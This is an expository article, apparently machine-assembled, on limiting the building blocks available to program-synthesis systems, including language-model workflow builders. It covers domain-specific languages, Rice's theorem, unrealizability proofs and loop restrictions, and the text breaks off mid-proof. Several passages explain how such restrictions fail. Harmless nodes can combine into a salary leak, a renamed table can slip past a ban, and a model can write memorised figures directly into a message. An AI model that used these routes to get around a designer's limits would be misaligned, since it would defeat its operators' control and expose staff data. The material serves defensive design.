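# Restricting the building blocks available to program-synthesis systems

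## Programs built from a fixed set of nodes

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of computer programs from a description of what they should do. The description may be a logical formula, a few example inputs and outputs, or a request in ordinary language. The system that writes the program, called a program synthesiser, is now usually a language model, a neural network that produces text or code one fragment at a time. Its designers can limit what it can produce by fixing the building blocks its programs may contain. If the blocks cannot delete a file, alone or in combination, the system cannot write a program that deletes one, whatever a user asks for.

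Restricting the building blocks of synthesised programs is a practice older than language models. In the lecture notes *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, Solar-Lezama (2018) distinguishes synthesis from compilation because a compiler translates by fixed rules, while a synthesiser searches for a program that meets the requirements. The notes treat control over both what the program does and which programs the search considers as part of synthesis.

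### Searching a small language

The search is hard because the number of candidate programs grows exponentially with program length. According to *Program Synthesis* (Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, 2017), the best system of its kind at the time could explore a space of 10^79 programs, but finding an expert's version of MD5, a standard function for fingerprinting data, required exploring a space of 10^5943. The usual remedy was a domain-specific language, which gives up general expressiveness for concise notation in one field (*DSL-Bench*, 2026). FlashFill, the Excel feature that fills in a column of text from an example or two, searches only programs in a language of string transformations.

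*Iterative Genetic Improvement* (Yuan and Banzhaf, 2022) uses a toy language with four functions (add, subtract, test whether two numbers are equal, and choose between two values based on a test), the constants 0 and 1, and two input numbers. Suppose the examples require 0 for the inputs 3 and 3, 7 for 2 and 5, 9 for 8 and 1, and 0 for 6 and 6. The program "if the inputs are equal, return 0, otherwise return their sum" fits these examples and needs only three function calls. No arrangement of the same eight pieces multiplies two arbitrary integers, so no search through this language can find a program that does.

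Neural networks were first used in this work to guide the search. In *Neural Program Search*, Polosukhin and Skidanov (2018) used a network to process a problem written in English and rank the symbols that might fill the next gap in a partial program, while the language's types ruled out symbols that could not fit. They listed the small languages of earlier systems as a shortcoming because they limit which programs a synthesiser can make. For anyone worried about what a synthesiser might write, that limit is the reason to use a small language.

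Language models trained on large amounts of public code removed the need for a small domain-specific language (DSL). *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) calls them a "DSL-free alternative". A model that writes Python can use everything Python offers, including operations the computer's owner does not want it to perform. Search over a fixed grammar is still used, sometimes guided by a language model, as in *Narcissus* (2026).

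### A network that places nodes

Graphics software such as Houdini and Blender gives users visual building blocks called nodes. Each node is one operation with typed inputs, typed outputs and some settings, and users make a program by wiring the outputs of some nodes to the inputs of others. The node library is the complete set of available nodes, and the program space is the set of all programs that the library and its wiring rules allow.

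Reich and Lasowski (2021) proposed in *Towards generating complex programs represented as node-trees with reinforcement learning* that a neural network should connect the nodes. Nodes appealed to them because each one can represent a lot of code. In Blender, a tree of only four nodes stood for more than 1,000 lines. Their own experiment was much simpler, with nodes that did arithmetic and a specification that was just the number the finished tree had to produce.

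The network built each tree one action at a time. It could create a node and move to it, change the current node's setting (making a number node hold 3, say), or step back to the previous node. With 8 possible actions and up to 25 in a row, there were 8^25 (about 3.8 × 10^22) action sequences. Different sequences can build the same tree, so the number of distinct programs is smaller. The network could not find valid trees by exploring on its own, so Reich and Lasowski replaced its choices with a ready-made correct sequence some of the time, 10 per cent in most training sessions. They ran the most successful sessions for about 20 million steps.

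The trained network hit the targets 1 to 6 and 9 exactly. Reich and Lasowski report an accuracy of 90 per cent for 10, 86 per cent for 7 and 8, 81 per cent for 11 and 75 per cent for 12. They give the same example program for 10, 11 and 12, which computes 3 × 3. Since 9 is 90 per cent of 10 and 75 per cent of 12, the figures seem to measure how close the answer came rather than how often it was right. The search missed a correct tree for 12, 3 × 3 + 3, which was in the program space and takes ten actions to build from the same nodes.

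That system is now only of historical interest, but the arrangement has become common. *ComfyUI-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model that takes a request, selects from a retrieved set of nodes for generating and editing images, and writes the finished workflow as code. The office-automation platform n8n sells a builder that selects, places and configures nodes from a plain-language description, according to n8n's *Use AI Workflow Builder*.

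### An office assistant with twelve nodes

Suppose a company runs an assistant of this kind. Staff type what they want, a language model assembles a workflow, and an interpreter executes it by running each node's implementation. Of the twelve nodes in the library, eight are ordinary and four are contested, meaning that a careful designer might refuse to include them.

| Node | What it does | Status |
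|---|---|---|
| ReadTable | Loads a named company table | Ordinary |
| Filter | Keeps the rows that meet a condition | Ordinary |
| Sort | Puts rows in order | Ordinary |
| Join | Combines two tables on a shared column | Ordinary |
| Sum | Adds up a column | Ordinary |
| Formula | Computes a new column by arithmetic on each row | Ordinary |
| DraftMessage | Turns a result into the text of a message | Ordinary |
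| SendMessage | Sends a message to an address | Ordinary |
| RunCode | Runs whatever code its settings contain | Contested |
| HttpRequest | Exchanges data with any web address | Contested |
| RepeatUntil | Runs a group of nodes again until a condition holds | Contested |
| CallWorkflow | Starts another saved workflow, or the same one | Contested |

A request to send the finance manager the total of overdue invoices becomes five nodes in a row: ReadTable, Filter, Sum, DraftMessage, SendMessage. The contested nodes, such as those that run code or call web addresses, are also useful, and n8n includes both types as standard. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, analysed 6,003 public n8n workflows that include a language model and found that about 19 per cent contained a cycle.

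Twelve nodes allow 12^5 = 248,832 possible sequences of five. Removing the contested four leaves 8^5 = 32,768, a cut of 87 per cent, but the count does not measure safety. Removing Filter, Sort, Sum and Formula instead would leave the same number of sequences, with RunCode and HttpRequest still available. The count also ignores the nodes' settings. The library without the contested four still permits ReadTable, Filter, Sort, DraftMessage, SendMessage, which is a harmless weekly digest if the table holds invoices and a serious leak if it holds salaries and the address belongs to an outsider. For the same reason, the count treats RunCode as a single choice, although that node can hold a program of any length.

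Another reason to distrust such percentages is that a program space can lose most of its programs and still do everything it could before. In *Modelling Program Spaces in Program Synthesis with Constraints*, Hinnerichs, Swinkels and colleagues (2025) used rules against redundancy to eliminate up to 99 per cent of the programs in some standard benchmark spaces. Sorting a list twice, for instance, gives the same result as sorting it once, so a program that does both sorts is redundant.

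### Three meanings of expressive power

It is more useful to ask what the remaining programs can do than how many there are. What programs can do is usually called their expressive power, which covers three things that a restriction can affect separately.

It most often refers to the functions that programs can compute, where a function is a fixed relation between inputs and outputs. *Effects for Efficiency* (2020) frames the comparison as whether some operation is programmable in one language and not expressible at all in another. Ordinary general-purpose languages working on plain data do not differ in this way, since they all compute the same class of functions, but the office library with RepeatUntil does differ from the library without it. For example, a workflow might need to count the levels between an employee and the top of the company, using a table that lists each employee's manager.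 One Join finds the manager and a second finds the manager's manager, so a workflow of ordinary nodes can climb only as many levels as it has Joins, while one with RepeatUntil can handle a hierarchy of any depth.

Expressive power can also refer to effects, meaning anything a program does beyond returning a value. *Effect-driven interpretation* (2025) distinguishes these effects from pure expressions, which only determine a result. Without SendMessage, a program can still compute every table and total and write a message with DraftMessage, but it cannot send the message. Effects are common in practice. In 68 per cent of the workflows that Tang and colleagues studied, a path led from the language model's output to an external action such as an email or a database entry.

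The choice of nodes also affects which programs are short enough for the synthesiser to find. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that enlarges its own library as it solves problems. After adding helpers such as "take the nth largest element", the system learned to sort a list of numbers with five function calls, a program it found in under ten minutes. Written in the original primitives, the same program needs 32 calls, and brute-force search would take more than 10^72 years to find it. Both libraries can express sorting, but the paper estimates that search effort grows roughly as breadth to the power of depth, where breadth is the number of likely choices at each step and depth is the length of the program. With twelve choices at each step, there are 248,832 possible sequences of five steps and about 3 × 10^34 of 32 steps.

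The functions that programs can compute, the effects they can have, and the length they need can change in opposite directions. A new node that packages existing ones adds no function or effect, but it may shorten a long program, useful or harmful, enough for the system to find it. Removing nodes tends to lengthen the programs that can still be written. *Tradeoffs in Metaprogramming* (Veldhuizen, 2006) examines this tradeoff across a series of progressively weaker languages for writing program generators. Each weaker language gives stronger guarantees but requires longer programs, in some cases by more than any computable function can bound.

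### Two reasons to restrict

For most of the field's history, designers kept libraries small to make search easier. Gulwani and colleagues advise making the program space large enough to include the programs people need in a domain but small enough to search efficiently. They say a designer can adjust the operators and the control structure (the rules for branching and repetition). This reason for a small library is weaker now that language models write long programs in general-purpose languages, but it has not disappeared. *SPA* (2026), which presents a planning language for AI agents, favours a small, uniform set of step types partly because a model then produces well-formed plans more consistently.

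The other reason to use a small language is safety, since a person or a checking program can reason about everything it permits. The language in *SPA* excludes arbitrary computation from its conditions and tool arguments so that a checker can decide whether a plan is safe without running it. Plans can still branch, iterate and act on the world. Chaudhuri notes more generally in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* that automatic verification tends to be efficient only for programs that are small or that split into parts a verifier can handle separately.

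These reasons sometimes lead to different choices about which nodes to cut. A designer who wants to make search easier drops the nodes that programs rarely need, and keeps HttpRequest if half the staff want exchange rates. But a designer concerned with safety may have to drop HttpRequest, because the access to any web address that makes it useful also lets it send company data anywhere on the web.

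### "Will not" and "cannot"

Instructing the model not to use RunCode, or training it until it stops, is easier than removing RunCode from the workflows. In *The control layer for AI*, Louf says that checking a model's output after the fact provides a probabilistic "will not", and contrasts this with "cannot", where the forbidden action lies outside the space of possible outputs. Louf's company sells software for the "cannot" approach, but the distinction is sound, and instructions and training also provide only a probabilistic "will not".

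*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) defines the model language as the set of programs a model generates with more than some small probability, and the constrained language as the set that an outside rule permits. Instructions and training shrink the model language by pushing unwanted programs below that probability, but the model can still generate them. If the office assistant wrote RunCode once in 100,000 requests and received 20,000 requests a day, a workflow containing it would appear about every five days. An attacker who could choose the wording of requests could get one sooner.

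Instructions often work very well. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026), models followed stated coding rules more than 99 per cent of the time when the rules matched what the models did by default. Compliance fell by about nine percentage points when the rules went against those defaults, and prohibitions ("do not use Y") appeared harder to follow than requirements ("use X"). *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines a simple failure of this kind, where a model told to name the capital of France without using the word "Paris" answers "Paris".

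*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches in a small experiment based on the party game Taboo, in which two fairly small models had to describe a word in Italian without using a list of related words. The smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, produced valid descriptions 34.0 per cent of the time when it wasn't told about the list, 91.2 per cent when the prompt forbade the words, and 98.5 per cent when software blocked the words during generation (constrained decoding). The other model, gpt-oss-20b with its reasoning switched on, did worse with blocking (92.3 per cent) than with instructions (97.4 per cent). Candussio and colleagues attribute nearly all the failures under blocking to the model saying the target word itself, which was not on the list of blocked words.

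The designer of a node system can also make a node unavailable at runtime. n8n's *Block specific nodes* describes a setting that stops the platform from loading listed nodes. Execute Command, which runs commands on the host computer, is blocked by default. A model may still write a blocked node's name into a workflow, but the interpreter has no implementation to run. The setting blocks only the nodes someone thought to list. In the office library, the salary leak uses only ReadTable, Filter, Sort, DraftMessage and SendMessage, so an assistant that cannot write RunCode can still write the leak.

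## Deciding what no program may do, and proving it

A designer first has to describe what must never happen, precisely enough for someone to check a program against the description. A list of banned nodes does not provide that description, as the salary leak shows.

The rule "keep salaries confidential" is too vague. One precise version is that no workflow may message an outside address after reading the salary table. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) formalises nearly the same rule, for file reads and network writes, as a condition on a trace, which is the sequence of states a program passes through in one run. A run breaks the salary rule if the workflow reads the salary table at one step and messages an outside address at a later step. Anyone with a log of the run can check this.

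The rule is stricter than the company needs. A workflow that totals the salary table for the finance manager and then asks an outside courier to collect an envelope breaks the rule without disclosing anything. The company wants outsiders to learn nothing about salaries from the messages they receive. Testing for this requires at least two runs of the same workflow, on copies of the company's data that differ only in the salaries. If the messages to outsiders differ, the salaries influenced them. This kind of requirement is called noninterference. Clarkson and Schneider point out that no condition on single runs can express it, because whether one run is acceptable depends on which other runs are possible.

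Their paper also contains a warning that removing possible runs from a program to make it safer can break secrecy, although it never breaks a single-run rule. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing arbitrarily among the three. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If an engineer removes the first two options, the program always prints the secret. Removing whole programs from a program space does not carry this risk, because it creates no new programs.

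### Text and behaviour

Both versions of the salary rule concern what a workflow does when it runs, whereas "contains no RunCode node" concerns only its text. Software can check that rule by reading the workflow. Hinnerichs and colleagues built their solver around rules of this type, such as requiring a piece of program, forbidding it or allowing it at most once. The solver treats each operation as a black box, so the rules work even for operations whose meaning nobody has formalised. Some synthesisers based on theorem provers offer a similar control. *Completeness of Synthesis under Realizability Assumptions using Superposition* (2026) describes one that lets users mark symbols that the finished program must not use.

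Banning certain text from a program prevents a behaviour only if the ban covers every way to produce that behaviour. *Decidable Synthesis of Programs with Uninterpreted Functions* (Krogmeier, Mathur and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a program records in b whether x is true, then has a gap for the synthesiser to fill. The new code must make y equal to b without mentioning x or b, which is impossible. If only x were banned, the synthesiser could copy b. Likewise, if an office bans programs from using the table named "Salaries", they can still get the same figures from a table named "Payroll backup" that holds them.

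### Rice's theorem

No algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether it would ever disclose a salary. If one could, restricted libraries would be unnecessary, because the model could write in any language and the company would run only the programs that passed the check. In its usual modern form, Rice's theorem rules out such an algorithm for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Rice (1953) proved the original result, which concerns the sets of numbers that programs can list, in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*.

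The proof turns a perfect checker into something known to be impossible. Suppose a program called LeakCheck always gives the right answer. Take any program A that only computes, and any input for it. Now write a new program T that does two things in order:

1. Run A on that input and ignore the result.
2. Email the salary table to an outsider.

T leaks the table if A eventually stops, but never reaches the email if A runs forever. We could therefore use LeakCheck's verdict on T to learn whether A stops, without running either program. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program stops, so LeakCheck cannot exist. The same construction, or its mirror image, works for any other behaviour in place of the email.

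Rice noted that the result still holds for primitive recursive functions, so the difficulty isn't limited to programs that can run forever. Primitive recursive functions are, roughly, those computed by programs in which each loop repeats a number of times fixed before it starts. A variant of T shows why the result still holds. It takes a number n, runs A for n steps, and emails the table only if A has finished by then. This program always stops, but whether it leaks the table for some value of n depends on whether A ever stops, so no algorithm can decide this for all such programs.

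Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that always stops and is always right about every program in a sufficiently expressive language. It still allows a checker that may refuse harmless programs, as well as what Rice called "special methods for particular functions". The theorem also covers only properties that some programs have and others lack. If a designer restricts the library until no program built from it can leak, the answer is the same for every program, and the checker only has to confirm that a workflow uses permitted nodes in permitted ways. The hard part is then proving, once for the whole library, that no such program can leak.

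### A proof that covers every program

The easiest properties to prove for a whole library are compositional, which means that every node has the property and connecting nodes preserves it. Every program, however large, then has the property too.

Suppose a library contains only the input x, the constant 2, addition and multiplication. The claim is that every program built from it returns an even number when x = 0.

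- **The smallest programs.** There are two, x and 2. At x = 0 they return 0 and 2, which are both even.
- **Larger programs.** Each one adds or multiplies the results of two smaller programs. If the smaller programs return even numbers, call them 2a and 2b. Their sum is 2(a + b) and their product is 4ab, which are both even.

By induction on program size, every program in this library returns an even number at x = 0. The function x + 1 returns 1 there, so no program in the library computes it.

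Four short checks cover infinitely many programs, and a change to the library requires checking only what is new. Subtraction is safe to add because 2a − 2b is even. Adding the constant 1 breaks the claim because 1 is odd. Adding division also breaks it, though less obviously, because 2 ÷ 2 = 1. A program can then compute x + 2 ÷ 2, which is odd when x is even. The proof does not cover odd inputs (the program x returns 3 when x = 3), and a function that passes the test may still be impossible to build from the library. For example, x − 2 equals −2 at x = 0, which is even, but the original four pieces cannot produce a negative number from that input.

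The same method works for effects. None of the eight ordinary nodes in the office library changes a stored table, whatever its settings, and a wire only passes a result along. So no workflow built only from these nodes, of any size, changes a stored table. The check has to cover every setting, because RunCode would look harmless if tested only with harmless code.

### Harmless nodes that leak together

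The induction fails at the connecting step for the property "discloses no salary to an outsider". ReadTable has this property when it runs alone, because its result isn't sent anywhere. SendMessage has it only when its input contains no salaries. If SendMessage accepts a table as an attachment, connecting the two can therefore send salaries to an outsider.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a small formal model of this failure. A system has a set of capabilities and some rules, each stating that certain capabilities together produce another. Applying the rules until nothing new appears gives the closure of the set, and the set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Let u₁ be reading the table, u₂ sending a message and f the forbidden leak, with a single rule that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. The sets {u₁} and {u₂} are both safe, because the rule adds nothing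 to either one alone. The set {u₁, u₂} is unsafe, because its closure is {u₁, u₂, f}.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The paper's contribution is to apply the mathematics to AI agents. Of 900 recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks, 42.6 per cent included a step that needed several capabilities at once. Most of those steps were presumably ordinary work, so the figure measures how often capabilities depend on each other, not how often combining them is dangerous. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a case much closer to the office leak. A user gives a coding assistant one add-on that only reads files and another that only uses the network. Each add-on passes a security policy against sending data out, but together they violate it.

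In Spera's model, removing capabilities from a safe set always leaves a safe set. Every unsafe library therefore contains at least one minimal dangerous combination, which stops being dangerous if any member is removed. For the salary leak, these include ReadTable with SendMessage and ReadTable with HttpRequest. RunCode may be a dangerous combination by itself, since its settings can hold code that both reads the salaries and sends them out. The designer has to break every such combination by removing or narrowing one of its members. For instance, a ReadTable that cannot read any table containing salaries would restore the node-by-node proof.

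### Unrealizable problems

The even-number proof depended on someone noticing that evenness was the right property. Researchers have automated the search for such proofs, mainly to make synthesis faster or to show that the program a synthesiser has found is optimal. They call a problem unrealizable if no program in the permitted grammar meets the specification. Computing x + 1 from x, 2, addition and multiplication is unrealizable.

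Proving that no program in an infinite space can do a task is difficult because the proof must cover every program. According to *Exact and Approximate Methods for Proving Unrealizability of Syntax-Guided Synthesis Problems* (2020), the general problem is undecidable. Partial methods can still settle some cases. The tool in *Proving Unrealizability for Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (2019) settled 59 of 132 test problems on which all existing solvers had run out of time. Those problems concerned arithmetic expressions, without assignments or loops.

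Kim, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Semantics-Guided Synthesis*, extended the approach to programs that have both. The user supplies a grammar, rules for what each construct does, and a specification, which in practice is a list of example inputs and outputs. Their tool, MESSY, translates all of this into logical implications:

- Syntax rules define which texts are programs. For example, if b is a condition and s is a statement, then "while b do s" is a program.
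- Semantic rules define what a program does to the values of its variables. One of them covers a loop whose condition is true, and states that the loop's result is whatever comes from running the body once and then running the loop again.
- A final rule states that the problem is realizable if some text t is a program and t gives the required output on every example.

MESSY passes these to Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, which tries to derive "realizable". A successful derivation contains a working program. If Z3 proves that no derivation exists, no working program exists.

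Kim and colleagues illustrate this with bitwise exclusive-or, an operation that compares two binary numbers and returns a 1 wherever their digits differ. The grammar allows one loop and any number of assignments to x and y, but the only operations on numbers are bitwise "and" and "or". For the inputs 6 and 9 the answer is 15, and the solver finds a program that produces it, because "or" gives the same result. For the inputs 14 and 15, which are 1110 and 1111 in binary, the answer is 1, or 0001. Both inputs have a 1 in the place worth 4, where the answer has a 0. Neither "and" nor "or" can turn two 1s into a 0, however often the loop repeats, so no program in the grammar works. Z3 found this argument without help. On another problem, adding the whole numbers from 1 to x, it found a version of the even-number proof. With x starting at 2 and y at 0, both variables stayed even because the grammar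 lacked the constant 1, so no program could produce the correct sum, 3.

With ten minutes for each problem, MESSY proved that 66 of 132 expression problems were unrealizable, as were 112 of 222 problems about programs with assignments and, in many cases, loops. It was much worse at finding programs, solving only 4 of 60 realizable expression problems and 8 of 67 realizable problems of the second kind. The paper's main novelty was handling an infinite program space and potentially endless loops at once, but only 8 of the 112 proofs involved both.

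For 17 of the 112, the tool's best exact method failed, but analyzing a coarser version of the problem succeeded. The tool tracked a single binary digit of each variable instead of its exact value, and treated that digit as "could be either" whenever the rules did not determine it. This overestimates what programs can do, so if the required output is unreachable in the coarse version, the real programs cannot reach it either. The analysis is inconclusive if the output appears reachable.

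### Later tools

*Semantics of Sets of Programs* (Kim, Nagy and colleagues, 2024) analyses a difficulty that loops create. Its example is the set of all loops of the form "while x < E, add 1 to x", where E is an even number. Starting from x = 0, every one of these loops ends with x even. A simple analysis records what the conditions in the set can do, but not which program each condition belongs to. At x = 0 some condition lets the loop continue (x < 2), and at x = 1 some condition stops it (x < 0). The analysis therefore concludes that x can end at 1, although no single program uses both conditions. The paper proves that this kind of analysis is exact for programs without loops but inexact for programs with them, and that the smallest sufficient fix is to follow each program on several inputs at once. It lists several uses for the work, including proving that every program in a small language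 satisfies a safety property, which is what a library designer needs to do.

*Accelerating Protocol Synthesis and Detecting Unrealizability with Interpretation Reduction* (2025) presents PolySemist, a tool that fills gaps in descriptions of how networked computers coordinate. It recognised 80 of 123 unrealizable problems within an hour each, while an earlier tool, Scythe, recognised 16. The paper distinguishes problems where the grammar for the gaps is too weak from those where the fixed parts around the gaps make every grammar fail. A designer would prefer a proof that covers every grammar, because it stays valid when someone adds a node.

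### Using such a proof for safety

To use these tools for safety, a designer would enter the node library as the grammar and the forbidden behaviour as the specification. A proof of unrealizability would then mean that no workflow built from the library has that behaviour. The encryption example in Krogmeier and colleagues has this form. The new code must recover a secret using an encrypted message, without referring to the key or to the secret itself. No code can do this for every possible method of encryption.

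A synthesised program normally has to meet its specification on every input, so the specification needs careful wording. If the designer specifies "emails the salary table to an outsider", a proof of unrealizability shows only that no workflow does so every time. A workflow that leaks only on Fridays could still exist. The designer should instead let the search choose the input as well as the program. For full secrecy, the search should look for a workflow and two sets of company data, differing only in the salaries, that lead to different outside messages. If no such combination exists, no workflow in the library lets salaries influence what outsiders receive.

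A specification can also be impossible for reasons unrelated to the library. *Program Synthesis for Non-Linear Real Arithmetic* (2026) gives the example of finding, for each x, a number y such that x² + y² lies between 0.9 and 1. When x = 2 there is no such y, so no program in any language can succeed. Similarly, if a designer accidentally described the leak in a contradictory way, they would just as easily get a proof that no program leaks, but the proof would be worthless. A sensible test is to put the dangerous nodes back and confirm that a leaking program now exists.

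Examples can also mislead, because a program can get every example right without doing the task in general. *Automating Unrealizability Logic* (2024) considers programs that may test y against constants and set x to a constant. None of them can copy every possible value of y into x, because each program contains only finitely many constants, but for any finite list of values, some program copies them all correctly. A company with 200 employees has a finite list of salaries, so a language model that has read the payroll can write the figures directly into a message's settings, and the workflow doesn't need ReadTable.

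Failing to find a leaking program is much weaker evidence than a proof that none exists. In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5, since superseded, one attempt at each of 433 problems from a synthesis competition. It solved 229 in the better of two output formats. All 433 problems had solutions, so treating its failures as proof of impossibility would have been wrong 204 times. A proof, however, is only as reliable as the rules that describe the nodes. If SendMessage also copies every message to an outside archive and the rules omit this, the proof will not cover that route.

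| Property | Can the library promise it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Programs made from x, 2, addition and multiplication return an even number at x = 0 | Yes | The starting values are even, and both operations keep them even |
| No workflow changes a stored table | Yes, with the eight ordinary nodes | None of them writes to a table under any setting |
| No workflow loads the salary table | Yes, if ReadTable always refuses it and the other nodes are ordinary | No other ordinary node loads stored data |
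| No salary reaches an outsider | Not with unrestricted ReadTable and SendMessage | Each node is harmless alone, and connecting them can create the leak |
| Every workflow does what its user wanted | No | The same workflow can be right for one request and wrong for another |

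## Removing loops and recursion

A designer can also guarantee that every workflow eventually stops by limiting how programs repeat steps. A loop repeats a group of instructions, and recursion lets a program call itself. In the office library, RepeatUntil is a loop and CallWorkflow allows recursion. Without them, a checker doesn't have to work out how often each part of a workflow will run.

Banning repetition altogether is only the strictest choice. The table runs from weakest to strongest.

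| Permitted repetition | What programs can compute | Does every program halt? | What the designer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a straight sequence, or a graph of nodes without cycles) | Whatever a fixed number of node runs can produce | Yes, if every node does | Tasks whose number of steps depends on the data |
| For-each over a finite list | Tasks that need a set number of passes for each item | Yes, if the list cannot grow during the loop | Searches that must go on until something turns up |
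| Bounded loops | The primitive recursive functions, which cover nearly all everyday arithmetic | Yes | Some functions that grow extremely fast |
| Recursion only on smaller inputs | Bounded loops and more, if programs can pass functions as values | Yes | The natural way to write some algorithms, and an interpreter for the language itself |
| Unrestricted loops | Everything computable | No | Any general guarantee of halting |

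### No loops, or one pass per item

A workflow without loops runs each node at most once, so it finishes if its nodes do. The nodes may still loop internally. A Sum node, for example, goes through every row of a table, but its implementation is fixed, so the designer can prove once that it always finishes.

The price is that the workflow's length limits what it can do, as with the management hierarchy that takes one Join per level.

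A short workflow without loops can still be slow to finish. If a column holds the same value in every row, joining a table to itself on that column pairs every row with every row, so 1,000 rows become a million. Joining the result to itself with a second Join gives 10^12 rows, and a third Join gives 10^24, more than any company could store.

A for-each node runs a group of nodes once for every item in a list. It adds little unless a value can carry over from one pass to the next, since Formula already handles the rows of a table separately. With a carried value, a workflow can find the top of a hierarchy by starting with one employee and running one pass for each person on the staff list, replacing the current person with that person's manager until there is no manager left. In a company of 200 people, no chain of managers has more than 199 steps, so 200 passes always suffice and the task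 doesn't need RepeatUntil. If the table wrongly lists two people as each other's manager, RepeatUntil would run forever, while the for-each stops after 200 passes.

The interpreter should copy the list before the first pass. If it rereads the list on each pass and the repeated nodes can add items, the loop may never end.

### The LOOP language

Meyer and Ritchie, in *The complexity of loop programs* (1967), built the same precaution into a language for numbers. A LOOP program stores non-negative integers in named registers and has five instructions:

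- X = Y copies one register into another.
- X = X + 1 adds one.
- X = 0 resets a register.
- LOOP X starts a block, which runs as many times as the number in X when the block begins.
- END closes the block.

Changing X inside the block does not change the number of repetitions, so "LOOP X, X = X + 1, END" doubles X. If X starts at 5, the block runs five times and X ends at 10. If the interpreter checked X again after each pass, this loop would never end.

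LOOP has no instruction for subtraction, but this program subtracts Y from X:

```
LOOP Y
  A = 0
  LOOP X
    X = A
    A = A + 1
  END
END
```

If X is 5, the inner loop sets X to 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn, leaving it one lower. The outer loop repeats this Y times, and X stops at zero if Y is larger. Leaving subtraction out of this language therefore does not prevent programs from reducing a number.

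Meyer and Ritchie proved that LOOP programs compute exactly the primitive recursive functions. These are the functions that can be built from simple operations, such as adding one or picking out one of several inputs, by feeding functions into one another and by primitive recursion. Primitive recursion defines a function f by its value at 0 and a rule for getting f(y + 1) from y and f(y). The factorial function, for instance, has f(0) = 1 and f(y + 1) = (y + 1) × f(y). Computing f(y) always takes y applications of the rule. Addition, multiplication, powers and the function that gives the xth prime number are all primitive recursive.

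The text of a LOOP program also gives a limit on its running time. Meyer and Ritchie define a series of functions in which f₁(x) is 2x and each later function applies the previous one x times, starting from 1. So f₂(x) is 2^x, and f₃(x) is a tower of x twos, each the exponent of the one below. A program with k instructions and loops nested n deep finishes within the number of steps found by applying fₙ k times, starting from the program's largest input.

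That limit also means that LOOP cannot compute the function that takes x and returns fₓ(x). For any fixed n and k, this function eventually outgrows fₙ applied k times, so no LOOP program runs long enough to output its value for every x. An ordinary program can compute it and always halts.

The limit is often far too high. For example, a program that sets T to 0 and then starts LOOP T skips the whole block, however many loops the block contains. Better analysis can catch individual cases like this, but Meyer and Ritchie proved that no algorithm can always decide whether a program with loops nested three or more deep belongs in a faster class than its nesting implies.

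### Recursion on smaller inputs

In *Elementary Strong Functional Programming*, Turner (1995) allows a function to call itself only on a piece of its input. For example, a function that adds up the numbers in a tree may call itself on each branch. The branches are smaller than the tree, and the tree is finite, so the calls eventually end. A compiler can check this rule by reading the program, and Telford and Turner require the check to be automatic in *Ensuring Termination in ESFP*.

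Turner also requires every basic operation to return a value for every input, so he defines 0 ÷ 0 as 0. In the resulting language, every expression finishes with a value of the expected type. Programmers can therefore safely use ordinary algebraic rules such as e − e = 0, which they can't assume in most languages because computing e might never finish. Turner first called this approach strong functional programming, then used the now common name, total, in *Total Functional Programming*.

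Turner's language can express functions that LOOP can't, because its functions can take other functions as inputs. A result of Kurt Gödel's shows that it can express every function that can be proved to always halt using first-order logic and the usual axioms of arithmetic. These include Ackermann's function, a close relative of fₓ(x).

Programmers have to rewrite some algorithms to fit the rule. For example, the fast way to compute x^n halves n at every step, which the rule forbids because n/2 is not one of the pieces from which the language builds n. Turner's version instead goes through the binary digits of n, dropping one digit per call. Turner estimated that about 80 per cent of the algorithms people ordinarily write already fit the rule, and conjectured that the rest could be rewritten without becoming slower.

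The blog post *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014) gives a less optimistic view. It uses the example of finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger. This always ends, because the sum of the two numbers keeps falling. But a language whose recursion can only count down by one can't express this reasoning directly, so the program needs a separate timer, which makes it longer and slower. Turner also says this problem is hard to express naturally.

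A total language cannot contain its own interpreter either. Suppose every workflow in a library halted, and the library had a node Run(w, x) that, like CallWorkflow, runs any saved workflow w on input x. Someone could then build a workflow D that takes the name of a workflow w, computes Run(w, w) and adds 1. Given its own name, D would have to return its own answer plus 1, but no number equals itself plus 1. D therefore never finishes, so the library is not total.

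The argument depends on what counts as an interpreter. Esolang, a wiki about unusual programming languages, cites a 2016 paper by Matt Brown and Jens Palsberg that presents a self-interpreter for F-omega, a language in which every program halts. Their interpreter accepts programs in a special typed encoding, which makes it impossible to construct D.

### Unrestricted loops and shorter programs

A language with few features can still be Turing-complete, meaning that it can compute anything any computer can, given enough time and memory. Kim (2024), in *Program Synthesis is Σ⁰₃-Complete*, uses such a language, which has assignments, if-statements, the four arithmetic operations and a loop that runs while a condition holds.

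It can also express loops that nobody knows how to analyse. One such loop starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. When *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* appeared, whether this loop always stops had been an open question for decades. Turner describes a choice between security, where every program halts, and universality, where programmers can write every halting program but also some that never halt.

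Unrestricted loops also allow shorter programs, even for functions that a total language can compute. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that the difference can be as large as anyone likes. To see why, pick a huge number N, such as 2^(2^1000), and write this program in an ordinary language:

1. List every program in the total language that is at most N characters long, and number them.
2. For an input k, run program k on k and return its answer plus 1.
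3. If the list has no program k, return 0.

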